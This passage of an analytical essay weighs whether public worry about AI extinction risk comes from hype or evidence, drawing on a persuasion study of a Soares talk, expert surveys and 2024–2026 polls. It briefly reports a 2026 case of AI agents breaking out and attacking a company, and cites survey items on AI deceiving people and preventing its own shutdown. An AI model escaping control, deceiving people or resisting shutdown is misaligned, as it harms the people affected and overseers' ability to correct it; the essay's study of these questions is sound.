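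The audience was unusual. They chose to attend an evening talk with a title about everyone dying, and their average estimate beforehand was three times that of the AI researchers who answered a similar question from AI Impacts in 2023. In a 2024 survey, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the statement on global priority. People who come to such a talk are probably open to its conclusion, so the study can't show whether the same hour would leave a random group of adults unmoved or move them more because they start lower.

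Even for this audience, the figures may exaggerate the effect. Forty people answered beforehand but not afterwards, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been more likely to leave early. If none of the forty changed their minds, the mean rise among everyone who answered the first survey would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4. People who had just applauded a speaker may also have felt pressure to agree with him, although the survey was anonymous. There was no comparison group and no later survey, and Soares was reporting on how persuasive his own talk was.

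AI experts seem harder to persuade. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field had some respondents read short texts on AI safety, including one by Stuart Russell. He reports a slight shift towards concern, but it was too small to establish that the texts had any effect. Most of these experts also didn't know some basic AI safety concepts, so unfamiliarity can't be the only thing that makes people persuadable.

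### Hype or evidence?

Public worry about losing control of AI has two common explanations. One is that it comes from hype in science fiction, news coverage and the industry's self-promotion. The other is that people are responding reasonably to evidence from expert warnings and real incidents.

The argument that hype drives the worry starts with how little people know about AI. In a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48% right on average. That is about what guessing would produce, unless "don't know" counted as wrong. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the dominant stories about AI come from science fiction authors' imaginations. In 2015, 44% of Americans were already worried about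 AI and human existence, though no AI system could then have escaped human control.

The case for treating expert warnings as evidence is that people routinely rely on experts about dangers they can't assess themselves. Few people can check a bridge's design, but it is sensible to stay off one if the typical engineer gives it even a 5% chance of collapse. The median AI researcher gave extinction or severe disempowerment a 5% chance in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and 10% in the 2024 round. *Big Bang, Low Bar* recounts that in 2023 the Washington Post could still call the danger "a purely hypothetical risk". Since July 2026 there has been a real case of AI agents breaking out and attacking a company, though people could still stop them. The focus groups behaved as reasonable sceptics should when they dismissed the executives and then took the break-in seriously.

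The two explanations make different predictions:

| | If hype explains the worry | If evidence explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI | People who know least worry most | People who know more worry at least as much |
| Trust in executives | People who trust them worry most | Distrust doesn't reduce worry and may add to it |
| Timing | Worry rises and falls with news coverage | Worry rises after incidents and new expert findings, and lasts |
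| Politics | Worry depends on which media people follow | Liberals and conservatives react alike |

The data on knowledge slightly favour the view that worry comes from evidence rather than hype. Rutgers found that 48% of people who use AI every day are worried about it, almost the same as the 50% of all adults. But daily users are a poor stand-in for informed people, since 82% of them said they understood the basics, yet they got only 49% of the statements right. The Future of Life Institute found that Americans with high knowledge scores were more likely to see the risks as good reasons not to develop very advanced AI. But its test included whether AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so believing some of the warnings helped people score well. AI experts, who know the most, expected less harm than the public did in 2024, which fits the hype explanation better.

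Low trust in AI leaders is evidence against industry promotion being the main cause of public concern. At most 26% of adults in the Quinnipiac poll had some trust in AI leaders or gave no answer, so this group can't make up most of the 73% who were concerned. Promotion could still raise concern indirectly if people read a warning in the news and later remember the claim but not who made it.

The timing of changes in public concern fits news coverage better than it fits evidence. In YouGov's polls, concern about extinction fell by ten points between April 2023 and December 2024. Experts hadn't withdrawn their warnings, and AI researchers were, if anything, slightly more worried by the end of that period. Films can't explain the fall either, because people had seen "Terminator" long before it. Films may explain why so many people were worried to begin with.

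The two explanations predict the same thing for 2026, since most people could learn of a break-in only from the news. Gallup found that attitudes to AI had improved for two years before cooling in 2026, most of all among young adults. Since March, Reuters/Ipsos has asked whether AI is having a negative impact on society, a much broader question than loss of control. In August 36% said yes, and by 20 September 39% did, the highest so far, but chance could explain a three-point rise between samples of about 1,300. In the September poll, 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, while most people in the August focus groups hadn't heard of the break-in. If worry did grow that month, the warnings probably contributed more than the incident. A better test will come when AI drops out of the headlines, because worry based on evidence should then fall less than it did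 in 2024.

Neither explanation predicted that the parties would swap positions. According to Rutgers, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%, while confidence among all adults had hardly changed. In between, Donald Trump returned to office and backed fast AI development, and Interia reports that he has called the fears a hoax. The parties may have moved in opposite directions because their supporters follow different media, but people may also just have taken their party's side. Politicians may therefore influence which warnings people believe at least as much as scientists or executives do, though there is the least experimental evidence about them.
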